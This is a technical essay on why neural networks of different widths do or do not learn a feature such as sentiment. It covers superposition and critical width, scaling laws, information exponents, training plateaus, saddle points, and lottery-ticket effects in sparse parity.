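Features that are active on about 9% of inputs, with strengths spread evenly around zero, have a kurtosis of 21. For four such features the formula gives:

| Importance | Capacity at width 2 | Capacity at width 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
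| 11 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.08 |

The third dimension goes mostly to the two features that had been sharing a dimension, and the previously missing feature gets only 8% of it. So extra width can make old features clearer and also add a new one, but the new one may be too weak to be of much use.

If the same features were active on at least 60% of inputs, their kurtosis would be 3 or less and sharing dimensions would no longer help. At width 2, one of the two features with importance 11 would get a whole dimension and the other would get none, although they are equally useful.

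### A critical width

A network can also represent some sparse features and not others when all are equally useful. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the 2022 toy network with up to 65,536 equally important features. Their main experiments used 10,000 features, of which an average of 50 were active on each input, with strengths between 0 and 2. In narrow networks, some features had directions of ordinary length and the rest had directions of almost no length. In wide networks, all the directions were about the same length. The critical width is the smallest width at which no feature has a direction of almost no length.

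A comparison of costs explains the split. Leaving a feature out costs its average squared strength, 4/3, times the share of inputs on which it is active:

$$L_{\text{out}} \approx \frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{E}{n}.$$

This cost is the same at every width. A represented feature suffers from crosstalk instead, and if the network represents $r$ of the $n$ features, the cost of each is about

$$L_{\text{in}} \approx \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{E^2 r}{n^2 m}\,\ln\frac{n}{E}.$$

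It grows with $r$ because every represented feature is a source of crosstalk for all the others. Now let $\rho = r/n$ be the share of features represented, and write $m^* = E\ln(n/E)$. The loss of the whole network, as a fraction of what it would be with no features represented, is

$$\rho^2\,\frac{m^*}{2m} + (1-\rho).$$

The minimum is at $\rho = m/m^*$, as long as that is no more than 1. The critical width is therefore $m^*$, which for 10,000 features with 50 active is $50 \times \ln 200$, or about 265. The formula gives these losses at half the critical width and at the critical width itself:

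| Share of features represented | Loss at width 132 | Loss at width 265 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At width 132, representing all 10,000 features is as bad as representing none, and the best network represents half. The first features to get a direction receive little crosstalk. Each additional feature receives more and also adds crosstalk to those already represented, until adding another would do as much harm as good. Each added neuron raises this stopping point by about 38 features. The number of represented features therefore rises continuously with width, even though any single feature is either clearly represented or almost entirely absent. *Toy Models of Superposition* had found that doubling the width doubled the number of features learned when all were equal.

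The figure of 265 is only a rough guide. Guo and colleagues derived the formula for the limit of large $E$ and much larger $n$, and their trained networks represented every feature at widths of 350 and above. The formula also has a constant in front, which equals 1 for these strengths. This constant implies that the critical width should rise when active features vary more in strength, but in the experiments it fell. The predicted dependence on $E$ and $n$ matched the experiments much better. When the researchers rescaled the width by $E\ln(n/E)$, the transitions for different numbers of active features lined up.

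In compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that recovers sparse signals from few measurements, the same expression gives the number of measurements needed to recover $n$ values of which $E$ are nonzero. Shi and colleagues point out that this number applies to methods that search for the active features. To read each feature with a single weighted sum and guarantee accuracy on every sparse input, a network needs a width that grows almost as fast as the square of $E$.

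If features are equal, chance must decide which ones a narrow network leaves out, since only the random starting weights and the order of the data distinguish them. In ten runs with different seeds, Guo and colleagues found almost no variation in the share of features represented, but which features were represented could still differ. At half the critical width, each feature would have a 50% chance of being missing from any one run and a 0.006% chance of being missing from all of 14 runs. If a small network lacks sentiment every time, something other than chance must therefore favor other features. Frequency is one such factor, because networks represented frequent features first when the frequencies were unequal. Unequal frequencies also raised the critical width.

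Some evidence of a critical width comes from outside the toy network. Guo and colleagues cite Sarkar and Deka's *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), in which narrow networks learned to imitate a language model. When the networks were below a critical width with the same $E\ln(n/E)$ form, their loss stopped falling at a level that Sarkar and Deka attribute to missing features.

### When every feature has a direction

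Two of the same researchers had earlier reached a seemingly different conclusion. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) describes networks in which every feature has a direction and extra width only reduces the crosstalk between features. The typical overlap between directions is $1/\sqrt{m}$ and the error grows with the square of the overlap, so the loss is proportional to $1/m$. This held for many distributions of feature frequencies, as long as frequency didn't fall too steeply from common features to rare ones.

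Liu and colleagues produced this state deliberately by adding a term to the training rule that pushes the length of every direction towards 1. With ordinary weight decay, networks of the same width represented only the most frequent features, and their loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. Guo and colleagues left out both the added term and weight decay. They found the first behavior above the critical width, where the loss fell roughly as $1/m$, and the second below it. The two papers' results are therefore consistent, and they suggest retraining any small network that lacks a feature with less weight decay, an experiment that takes little compute.

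To test the $1/m$ law on language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. A language model's output layer has one direction for every token it can write. In four families of models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap of these directions was roughly $1/m$. The researchers then fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0,$$

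where $L_0$ covers everything that doesn't depend on size, including the unpredictability of language itself. The exponent $\alpha$ came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a set of models from DeepMind, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results. With an exponent of 0.91, a network eight times as wide keeps about 15% of the part of the loss that depends on width, compared with 12.5% under an exact $1/m$ law.

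An exponent close to 1 is weak evidence for the mechanism. The wider models in these families also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues accept that better processing in those layers may explain part of the improvement. They mention another theory that predicts $1/m$ because a wide network averages over many noisy copies of the same computation, though that theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a certain view of the output layer but do not show what lowers the loss in the network as a whole.

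The token measurements are even weaker evidence about the review network. It predicts one of 256 possible bytes, so the 256 directions of its output layer could all be at right angles even at width 500. Any crowding would have to involve internal features such as sentiment, which Liu and colleagues didn't measure.

### More features or sharper ones

Whether a larger network gains features or only reads them more clearly depends on where the two widths lie relative to the critical one. For equal features, the formula of Guo and colleagues gives these critical widths:

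| Active features | 10,000 features | 100,000 features | 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 265 | 380 | 495 |
| 100 | 461 | 691 | 921 |
| 200 | 782 | 1,243 | 1,703 |

The number of active features matters far more than the total. A width of 4,000 exceeds every entry in the table, but 500 exceeds only some. With 50 active features, the 500-cell network would have room for all the features, and the larger network would only reduce crosstalk. With 200 active out of 100,000, the small network would represent about 40% of the features and the large one all of them. Nobody knows which row or column of the table applies to Amazon reviews.

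A larger network can seem to have a new capability when it only reads a feature with less crosstalk from others. Suppose sentiment adds 0.15 to its reading in positive reviews and subtracts 0.15 in negative ones, while 50 other features are active at strength 1. The sign of the reading gives the right answer for 68% of reviews at width 500 and 91% at width 4,000. Someone could easily conclude that the smaller network fails to capture sentiment, although both networks have a sentiment direction of the same strength. If sentiment had strength 1 like the other features, the smaller network would be right 99.9% of the time. Crosstalk is therefore a plausible explanation for a missing capability only if the network represents the feature faintly or has a very large number of other features active at once.

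The change is much more abrupt when a task needs many features to be right together. Take again 10,000 features with 50 active at strength 1, and count a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. If errors on different features are independent, the results are:

| Width | Typical crosstalk | False alarms per input | Inputs with every feature right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.32 | 570 | 0% |
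| 1,000 | 0.22 | 126 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 8 | 0.04% |
| 4,000 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 96% |

Each doubling of the width reduces crosstalk by 29%, yet nearly all of the success appears at the last doubling. This is partly the scoring effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described for long answers, but here a later layer, rather than the scoring, could require every feature to be right. Raising the threshold a little above 0.5 lets the network of width 2,000 succeed on more than 40% of inputs but doesn't help the network of width 1,000, so the jump only moves to a smaller width.

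### Testing the 500-cell network for room

We can distinguish a dropped feature from a noisy one by training networks at several widths between 500 and 4,000 and measuring how strongly each represents sentiment. To measure this, we subtract the layer's average activity over negative reviews from its average over positive ones, then compare the length of the difference with the overall size of the layer's activity. If the small networks dropped sentiment, this relative length should be close to zero in the narrowest networks and rise sharply at some width. If crosstalk was the problem, the relative length should stay about the same while the scatter of the readings shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Both measurements need the random-weights control.

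The second check uses a single network. Crosstalk comes from other active features, so readings should vary more on reviews that mention delivery, price, packaging and a previous purchase than on reviews that make one point. A dropped feature gives no usable reading on either kind of review. Longer reviews can also be harder to judge for other reasons, such as mixed opinions, so the comparison should use reviews whose sentiment is equally obvious to people.

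We can also change how crowded the layer is. A new 500-cell network trained only on book reviews has fewer topics and product words to represent, which should lower its critical width. If it develops a sentiment direction after the same number of updates, while networks trained on all products don't, lack of room becomes a good explanation. But the narrower data could also make sentiment easier to learn. To control for this, we can train a network on equally narrow text and add an unrelated task that fills the layer with other features. If that network doesn't develop a sentiment direction, crowding is the more likely cause, although the second task could also have interfered with training directly.

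Counting the features would be more direct but is hard. Sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into a few active directions at a time, could give estimates of $n$ and $E$. Shi and colleagues note that these tools can split one network feature into several, so the count depends partly on the tool. Counting neurons that respond to several features can't replace counting the features themselves, because random starting weights can put two features on the same neuron, and training may leave them there even when the layer has spare width.

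Existing results provide little evidence about whether the feature has room in the review network. Denk's networks improved steadily with size, which fits a gradual fall in crosstalk better than the sudden appearance of a missing direction. But the larger networks also predicted the text better overall, which could produce the same trend.

### What the toy networks leave out

In both toy models of the critical width and the $1/m$ law, the features are mostly independent and the loss counts errors on each one directly. Real features are often related. For example, a review that mentions a refund is usually negative. Such links can make room by letting one direction serve two features, or create more crosstalk because the features are active together. Guo and colleagues found that the critical width rises when the number of active features varies more from input to input. In the extreme case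 where all features are always active together, a single direction could record whether they are present.

The number 265 shouldn't be compared directly with the 500 cells of a real network, for three reasons. Sentiment lowers the review network's loss only indirectly, which may make the feature's effective importance small. The toy networks only store and restore features already in their input, while a real layer must also compute new ones, which takes extra width. An LSTM must also keep features over many characters, including some it won't need until later.

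The largest difference is the starting point. The toy inputs list every feature separately, and Guo and colleagues started training with a full-length random direction for each of the 10,000 features, so training only had to determine which directions to keep and how to arrange them. The review network started with random weights and received a stream of characters, in which no single input represents sentiment, so it could fail to learn a sentiment direction even if it had plenty of room for one.

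## Why training is slow to find a feature in a high-dimensional space

Besides describing features that are seldom active, "sparse" can describe a high-dimensional space, meaning that the space is so large that a random point in it is almost never close to any particular target. This slows training because training starts from random weights and has to reach the ones that compute the feature.

### A random start is close to nothing in particular

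Suppose a neuron has $d$ inputs and the feature corresponds to a single direction in the $d$-dimensional input space. Training has to turn the neuron's weights towards that direction. Let the overlap $a$ be the cosine of the angle between the weights and the feature's direction, so that $a = 1$ when they point the same way. For random starting weights, $a$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so with 500 inputs, the weights start about 87 degrees away from the feature's direction.

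With 500 inputs, the chance of starting with an overlap above 0.5 or below −0.5 is less than one in $10^{26}$, so trying more seeds will not find a good start.

A poor start would do little harm if the gradient there were large, but for many tasks it is close to zero. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024), in *Escaping mediocrity*, work through a task in which the correct answer is the square of the feature's value. The neuron also squares its weighted sum, so it only has to find the right direction. If the weights keep a fixed length, the loss is

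$$2(1-a^2),$$

plus a constant for any noise in the answers. The slope of this loss, as the weights turn towards the feature, is steepest at an angle of 45 degrees, where it is 2. With 10,000 inputs, the neuron starts at an overlap of about 0.01, where the slope is only 0.04 and the loss is 1.9998 out of a possible 2. Arnaboldi and colleagues compare this landscape to a flat golf course with a single hole.

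### How the plateau arises

For other tasks, the loss near $a = 0$ is a constant minus a multiple of $a^k$, where $k$ is a whole number. In the squaring task, $k$ is 2. The gradient is then proportional to $a^{k-1}$. If we leave out noise and choose the unit of time so that the constant is 1, the overlap grows according to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^{k-1}, \qquad a(0) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For $k = 2$, the overlap grows exponentially, because its growth rate is proportional to its size. For $k = 3$, the solution is $a = 1/(\sqrt{d} - t)$, so $1/a$ falls by 1 in each unit of time. For $k = 4$, it is $1/a^2$ that falls steadily, by 2 per unit. The time needed to reach an overlap of one half is:

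| $k$ | Time to reach $a = 0.5$ | With 100 inputs | With 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\tfrac12 - 1/\sqrt{d}$ | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 2 | $\ln(\sqrt{d}/2)$ | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | $\sqrt{d} - 2$ | 8 | 98 |
| 4 | $(d-4)/2$ | 48 | 4,998 |

The search time grows with the number of inputs $d$, as $\log d$ for $k = 2$, $\sqrt{d}$ for $k = 3$ and $d$ for $k = 4$. Multiplying the number of inputs by 100 makes the search about 2.4 times as long when $k$ is 2 and 104 times as long when $k$ is 4.

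The loss barely moves during most of this time. With $k = 3$ and 10,000 inputs, the overlap is 0.02 at time 50, 0.1 at time 90 and 0.5 at time 98. The loss depends on the cube of the overlap, so at time 90 it has fallen by only 0.1% of the total possible drop. Someone who stopped the run then would report that the network had learned nothing, although 92% of the time needed to reach an overlap of 0.5 had passed.

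### What determines k

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) call $k$ the information exponent in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. It measures how indirectly the data reveal the feature. Let $z$ be the feature's value, and suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed. Then $k$ is the lowest power of $z$ that correlates with the correct answer. For example, $k$ is 1 if the answer is $z$ itself or $z$ with negative values replaced by zero, and 2 if the answer is $z^2$ or the absolute value of $z$.

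An answer of $z^3 - 3z$ has $k = 3$. The averages of $z^2$, $z^4$ and $z^6$ are 1, 3 and 15, so multiplying the answer by $z$ and averaging gives $3 - 3 = 0$. Multiplying by $z^2$ also gives an average of 0, because positive and negative values cancel. The lowest power that gives a nonzero average is $z^3$, which gives $15 - 9 = 6$. Without the term $-3z$, $k$ would be 1, so a small change to a task can greatly change how long training takes.

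Tasks that depend on a combination of features can have a high exponent too. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) shows that if the answer is a product of $p$ separate values, each averaging zero, then $k = p$. The XOR task with "not" and "bad" is similar. If each word appeared in half of all reviews, independently of the other, neither word by itself would help predict sentiment, but the pair would. In real reviews, "bad" usually appears without "not", so it helps predict sentiment by itself.

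Sentiment therefore probably has a low exponent in a network that already represents words. But the review network reads single characters, and a letter such as "g" gives almost no evidence of whether the reviewer is happy, so the network has to combine several letters first. Learning words would then make sentiment easier to find, which would fit Sutskever's observation that networks learn spelling before meaning. Nobody has measured the exponent for the review network, so this is only a plausible explanation.

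### Why noise makes the search much longer

The times in the table assume a gradient averaged over all possible data. Real training estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and on a plateau most of that estimate is noise. Each update then moves the weights a little in all $d$ directions, of which only one leads to the feature. Brito (2026), in *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs*, gives a formula for the result. If the noise has strength 1 and the step size is $\eta$, one example changes the overlap by about

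$$\Delta a \approx \eta\,a^{k-1} - \tfrac12\,\eta^2\,d\,a.$$

The first term is the pull towards the feature. The second is the overlap lost to random movement when we scale the weights back to their original length. Larger steps increase both terms, but the second grows with the square of the step size. The best step size is $a^{k-2}/d$, which increases the overlap by $a^{2k-3}/(2d)$ per example.

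Adding up these gains from $a = 1/\sqrt{d}$ gives the number of examples needed. It is about $d \log d$ for $k = 2$, about $d^2$ for $k = 3$, and in general proportional to $d^{k-1}$ for higher exponents. Ignoring constants:

| $k$ | Examples with 100 inputs | Examples with 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 460 | 92,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 4 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

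Ben Arous and colleagues had already proved these thresholds, up to logarithmic factors, for training that uses each example once. They also proved that when $k$ is 2 or more and $d$ is large, training uses nearly all its examples in the search. Once the overlap is substantial, the rest of training needs only about $d$ examples, whatever the exponent.

In their simulations with 3,000 inputs, training runs from random starts used 300,000 examples for the answer $z^2$ and 90 million for $z^3 - 3z$, almost all of them to reach a noticeable overlap. When the weights started at an overlap of 0.5, training converged quickly on both tasks in runs of 1.5 million examples.

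These proofs covered a simplified form of training that keeps the weights at a fixed length. Barzilai and Shamir proved a similar lower limit for ordinary training on one example at a time, which also applies to deep networks under some conditions. They describe the weights as moving almost like a random walk while the loss stays near its starting value.

They also give a case in which a network can easily represent the answer but training can't find it. The answer is the sine of a weighted sum whose weights are so large that the sine oscillates very fast. Although $k$ is 1, the gradient is exponentially small. Even if the network's neurons compute sines, so that a single neuron with the right weights would compute the answer exactly, the number of training steps required grows faster than any power of $d$. Adding neurons doesn't help if their number grows no faster than a power of $d$.

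### Ways around a high exponent

The number of examples needed also depends on the training method. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues studied training that reuses the whole dataset at every step in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026). When the answer was $z^2$ with large values cut off, reusing the data reduced the number of examples from about $d \log d$ to about $d$. It did not give this reduction with the plain square and the same loss.

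Transforming the answers before training can lower the information exponent $k$, as *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) explains. For instance, squaring the answer $z^3 - 3z$ makes it correlate with $z^2$, which lowers $k$ from 3 to 2. Reusing examples can also overcome the limits set by the information exponent, according to *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025).

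The same paper proves that a small random bias in the inputs makes any answer of this kind efficiently learnable. Shifting $z$ by a small amount $b$ shows why. The answer $z^3 - 3z$ becomes

$$z^3 - 3z + 3b(z^2 - 1) + 3b^2 z + \text{constant},$$

and the term $3b^2 z$ correlates directly with $z$, so the exponent falls to 1. Real inputs are seldom balanced perfectly around zero, and Barzilai and Shamir note that most functions have an exponent of at most 2 anyway. High exponents are therefore probably rare in practice. But a shift of 0.1 gives a term of only $0.03z$, and so weak a signal can still leave a long plateau.

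### One neuron and many features

So far the neuron has had only one feature to find. Brito studied a neuron trained without labels on a mixture of $K$ sparse features. Its learning rule strengthens the weights of inputs that are active when the neuron responds strongly. Training succeeds if the weights line up with any one of the features.

When there are as many features as inputs, Brito can count the points where the gradient is zero. At each such point, every weight is positive, negative or zero, and all the nonzero weights have the same size. This gives $3^d$ patterns. In $2d$ of them only one weight is nonzero, and these are the solutions. In another $2^d$ no weight is zero, and these are the worst points. After also leaving out the pattern with all weights at zero,

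$$3^d - 2^d - 2d - 1$$

patterns remain. They are saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as the height of a mountain pass does. There are 12 of them with 3 inputs and 58,004 with 10.

Having many features to choose from improves the start, but only slightly. The largest of the $K$ starting overlaps is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{d}}.$$

With 500 inputs, this is 0.19 for 10,000 features and 0.24 for a million, compared with the typical 0.045 for a single feature.

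The gradient is proportional to $a^2$ if the features have asymmetric distributions (for example, usually a little below average and occasionally far above it), which corresponds to $k = 3$. For symmetric distributions it is proportional to $a^3$, which corresponds to $k = 4$. The number of examples needed is proportional to $d/a_0^2$ in the asymmetric case and $d/a_0^4$ in the symmetric one, where $a_0$ is the starting overlap. Putting in the larger starting overlap gives

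$$\frac{d^2}{\log K} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d^3}{(\log K)^2}.$$

These match the earlier thresholds of $d^2$ and $d^3$, except for the logarithms that come from the choice of features. Brito confirmed the asymmetric result in simulations averaged over 100 runs.

Having several features available to learn helps less when the goal is a particular one, such as sentiment. The neuron's initial overlap with that feature is still only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the neuron will more likely line up with another feature that it started closer to.

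### Saddle points as the obstacle

Long before these results, researchers suspected that saddle points slow training. An older worry was that training would get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argued that this should be rare when there are many weights. At a local minimum, the loss has to curve upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the chance of them all curving up would be about one in a thousand with 10 directions and one in $10^{30}$ with 100. Most points with zero gradient and a high loss should therefore be saddle points, and the flat regions around them can look like local minima.

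One of their experiments resembles the case of the review network. They trained a recurrent network of 120 units to predict the next character of a text until its error stopped improving. When they switched to an optimizer designed to move away from saddle points, the error dropped significantly, so the network had not reached the limit of what 120 units could do. This doesn't prove that a saddle point caused the stall, because the new optimizer also rescaled the steps in each direction. The experiment also didn't test for any particular capability.

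In theory, saddle points can greatly delay training. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a function on which gradient descent passes close to $d$ saddle points in a row. Each takes longer to escape than the one before by a constant factor, so the total time is exponential in $d$. Adding small random movements makes the time polynomial in $d$. For the squaring task, however, Arnaboldi and colleagues found that noise did not speed up the escape.

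A recent result for a more ordinary network is much milder. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies two neurons trained to imitate two others. All four output zero when the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. The paper proves that, as long as neither trained neuron has all its weights at zero, every point with zero gradient is either a perfect solution or a saddle point. When the weights start small, both neurons first turn towards the average of the two target directions. They stay near a saddle point there for a while, then separate, each moving to its own target.

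The average direction has exponent 1, and the difference between the two targets has exponent 2. The time to escape the saddle point should therefore grow only as $\tfrac12\log d$, so going from 500 to 4,000 inputs would add only about one unit of time. Simulations with five seeds per setting confirmed the logarithmic growth, and the remaining training time hardly depended on $d$. The analysis assumes a gradient without noise, and the proof of the escape time also requires an initialization that meets certain conditions.

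The number of saddle points is therefore a poor guide to training time. Brito's neuron has exponentially many, but its training time grows only as a power of $d$. Training time depends more on how close the starting weights are to a flat region and how weak the gradient is there.

### Signs of a plateau

If a small network lacks a feature because its training is stuck on a plateau, the loss on text where the feature aids prediction should stay flat for a long time and then drop quickly. This may not be visible in the total loss, which also changes as the network learns other things. For sentiment, we could measure the loss only at points where sentiment helps to predict the next word, such as after "it arrived and I". We could also train a probe on copies of the network saved during training, since the feature may become readable before it noticeably improves the predictions.

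The time of the drop should vary between seeds. With $k = 3$ and noisy training, the number of examples needed is proportional to $1/a_0^2$, so a run that starts with half the typical overlap takes about four times as long, and one that starts with twice the overlap takes about a quarter as long. If training stops at a fixed point, some runs will have found the feature and others won't have. This could produce two clusters of scores like the ones Zhao and colleagues found for addition, although other causes could too.

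Another test is to compute the gradient separately on two large groups of reviews and measure how much the results overlap. On a plateau, the two gradients should hardly overlap, because noise dominates both. The same is true at a minimum, so we also have to check whether the loss curves downwards in some direction. If it does, the network could still improve.

The clearest test is a warm start, in which we train a 500-cell network on labelled reviews just long enough to give it a weak sentiment direction, then train it to predict characters as usual. If the direction grows stronger and the network ends with a lower loss than ordinary runs, its weights can hold sentiment and the random start was the problem. If the direction fades, the cause is more likely too little capacity or interference from other tasks. A control network should get the same brief training with shuffled labels, because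 extra training of any kind might help.

If any run succeeds, its saved copies can be used to estimate $k$. We take the feature's final direction in the weights and compute the overlap $a$ between that direction and the weights in each earlier copy. During the escape, $\log a$ should rise in a straight line if $k = 2$, and $1/a$ should fall in a straight line if $k = 3$. This works best for a neuron whose inputs are fixed. In later layers the inputs change during training, which may also bend the lines.

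### Larger networks should be slower

The larger of the two review networks learned sentiment, but it seems that it should not have if high-dimensional search were the whole explanation. LSTM cells feed into one another, so going from 500 to 4,000 cells makes $d$ about eight times as large. The number of examples needed should then rise about 11-fold for $k = 2$, 64-fold for $k = 3$ and 512-fold for $k = 4$.

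Radford and colleagues trained their network on about 33 billion characters. For $k = 3$, ignoring constants, a cell with 500 inputs needs 250,000 examples and one with 4,000 inputs needs 16 million, so the training data should be more than enough for both. But sentiment affects only some characters, and the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the signal's strength. If the signal were 100 times weaker, the cells would need 2.5 billion and 160 billion examples, so the small network would learn sentiment within 33 billion characters but the large one would not.

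Experiments by Dauphin and colleagues also suggest that larger networks had more trouble with saddle points. On small images, their optimizer and ordinary gradient descent did about equally well with the smallest network, but ordinary gradient descent fell further behind as networks grew.

The objection is weaker if a wider layer doesn't give each neuron more independent inputs. In a network without recurrent connections, the number of inputs to the first layer depends on the data, not the width. In later layers, the activities of many neurons may rise and fall together. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) shows that the training time then depends on an effective dimension, which reflects how the inputs vary, rather than on the number of inputs. For example, if the variance along the $i$-th direction is proportional to $1/i^2$, the first 10 directions contain 94%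 of the total variance whether there are 500 inputs or 4,000.

*Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) studied the squaring task with inputs that vary mostly along a few directions. Training could leave the plateau sooner than with evenly spread inputs, but it then took longer to learn the parts of the answer that lay along directions with little variance. If sentiment accounts for only a small part of the activity in a layer, the network might learn it late even though the effective dimension is low.

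Another way to avoid the problem is to widen the layer without giving each neuron more inputs. Brito concludes that too many inputs make learning impractical, and suggests this is one reason many image networks connect each neuron to only a small patch of the image. The success of OpenAI's wide networks with most weights fixed at zero fits this idea, because each unit had only about a fifth as many inputs as in an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters. But the extra width could have helped in other ways, so shorter searches may not be the reason.

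A plateau can explain why a network large enough to represent a feature still lacks it after a given amount of training, why the feature may appear suddenly if training continues, and why some seeds learn it before others. The exact exponents come from simple models with one target and independent, normally distributed inputs. The review network learned many features at once and was trained with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, so its training times could be quite different from what those exponents predict.

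Even if the effective dimension were the same in both networks, their searches would only be equally long, which wouldn't explain why the larger network succeeds and the smaller one fails. Something else must improve with size by enough to outweigh any extra search time. One candidate is the number of neurons, since each starts training at a different random point.

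## Why more neurons can shorten the search

A wide layer starts its search from many random points at once. It may need only one or a few neurons to start in a good place to learn a feature. Extra neurons make such a start more likely, so a wide network could find a feature sooner than a narrow one, even if each of its neurons has a harder search.

### Three switches out of fifty

A common test problem is sparse parity. Of $n$ switches on a wall, $k$ control a light bulb, and flipping any one of those $k$ changes whether the bulb is on. A network is shown random settings of all the switches and the resulting state of the bulb, and has to learn to predict that state from the switches. XOR is the case $k = 2$. As with XOR, knowing all but one of the right switches doesn't help predict the bulb's state, so the information exponent is $k$.

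With 50 switches and $k = 3$, there are 19,600 possible triples. Each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 25 examples nearly always contain enough information to identify the right triple, and the hard part is searching for it.

Suppose each neuron initially reads only three switches, chosen at random. A layer of 100 neurons then has a 0.5% chance of including one that reads the right three, and a layer of 20,000 has a 64% chance.

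A neuron can also start by reading more switches than it needs. It is then more likely to include the right three, but training has to pick them out from more candidates. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, analyzed this trade-off. A neuron that reads $s$ switches includes the right ones with a probability of roughly $(s/n)^k$, and the number of examples it then needs grows as $s^{k-1}$. For three switches out of 50:

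| Switches each neuron reads at the start | Chance that they include the right three | Neurons for a 95% chance that one includes them | Examples needed, compared with reading all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 5,871 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 488 | 4% |
| 25 | 12% | 24 | 25% |
| 50 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The proof requires an even $k$ and a large enough $s$, so these numbers only illustrate the trend. A wide network can learn from little data because some of its neurons start with few candidate switches.

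Edelman and colleagues also proved a limit on what any mix of resources can achieve. Let $P$ be the number of parameters, $T$ the number of training steps and $\tau$ the largest error in any entry of the estimated gradient. To succeed with a probability above $\delta$, whichever switches control the bulb, training needs

$$\frac{P\,T}{\tau^2} > \frac{\delta}{2}\binom{n}{k},$$

where the last factor is the number of ways to choose $k$ switches out of $n$. An estimate with error $\tau$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples. Parameters, steps and examples therefore multiply, and more of one may make up for less of another. Anyone willing to accept a low chance of success can manage with less of everything.

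For small problems, real training takes many more steps than this bound requires. With 50 switches and $k = 3$, the right side is at most 9,800. A network with 100 hidden neurons has about 5,200 parameters, so two training steps would satisfy the bound.

Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 networks to see which trades work in practice. Each network had one hidden layer of 10 to 100,000 neurons and learned from 100 to a million examples, with 50 runs for each combination. A run succeeded if the network got at least 90% of new examples right within 100,000 training steps.

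With the amount of data fixed, widening the network never lowered the success rate, apart from differences small enough to be due to chance. At some dataset sizes, it raised the rate from 0% to 100%. Adding data improved the success rate less reliably. At some widths, the rate fell as the dataset grew and recovered only when the dataset was much larger. The researchers could not explain this pattern.

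### The neurons that got lucky

If width helps by giving the network more chances, a few neurons with lucky starting weights should account for most of its success. Edelman and colleagues tested this with a network of 100 neurons and a bulb controlled by five of 50 switches. Each neuron initially read two random switches. After training, they kept the five neurons with the largest weights, reset them to their starting weights and trained them again without the other 95.

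The five neurons quickly learned the task again, even when the training examples came in a different random order. With new random starting weights, most runs did not improve this quickly. Five neurons were therefore enough for the task, but whether they learned it quickly depended on their starting weights.

Such starts are rare because two random switches are both among the right five only 0.8% of the time. At least one neuron starts with such a pair in 56% of networks with 100 neurons, but in only 4% of networks with five. A neuron that starts with one right switch may also help, so these probabilities explain only part of the result.

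The lottery ticket hypothesis generalizes this idea. As *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) explains, Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019 that a large random network contains a smaller one, the "ticket", that could match the large one if trained alone from the same starting weights. Researchers have made little progress in finding tickets before training the large network, so they usually have to train it first.

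Wide networks also seem to contain many usable tickets. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) compared several rules for choosing which weights to keep. The choice of rule mattered a lot in narrow networks, but at widths of 128 to 256 every rule gave nearly perfect accuracy.

### Ordinary starting weights give less variety

Most networks start with a small random weight on every input, instead of a few large weights and many zeros. The neurons' starting points then differ much less in quality. The best starting overlap that any of $N$ neurons has with a given feature is about $\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$, the same formula as for one neuron choosing among $N$ features. Going from 100 neurons to 10,000 doubles $\ln N$, so the best start improves only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The formulas for a single neuron then give these savings:

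| $k$ | Training is shorter, without noise | Fewer examples, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 2.8 times | 8 times |

These results are calculated, not measured, and they assume that each neuron learns alone. For comparison, if the search were random guessing, 100 times as many neurons would make it 100 times as fast.

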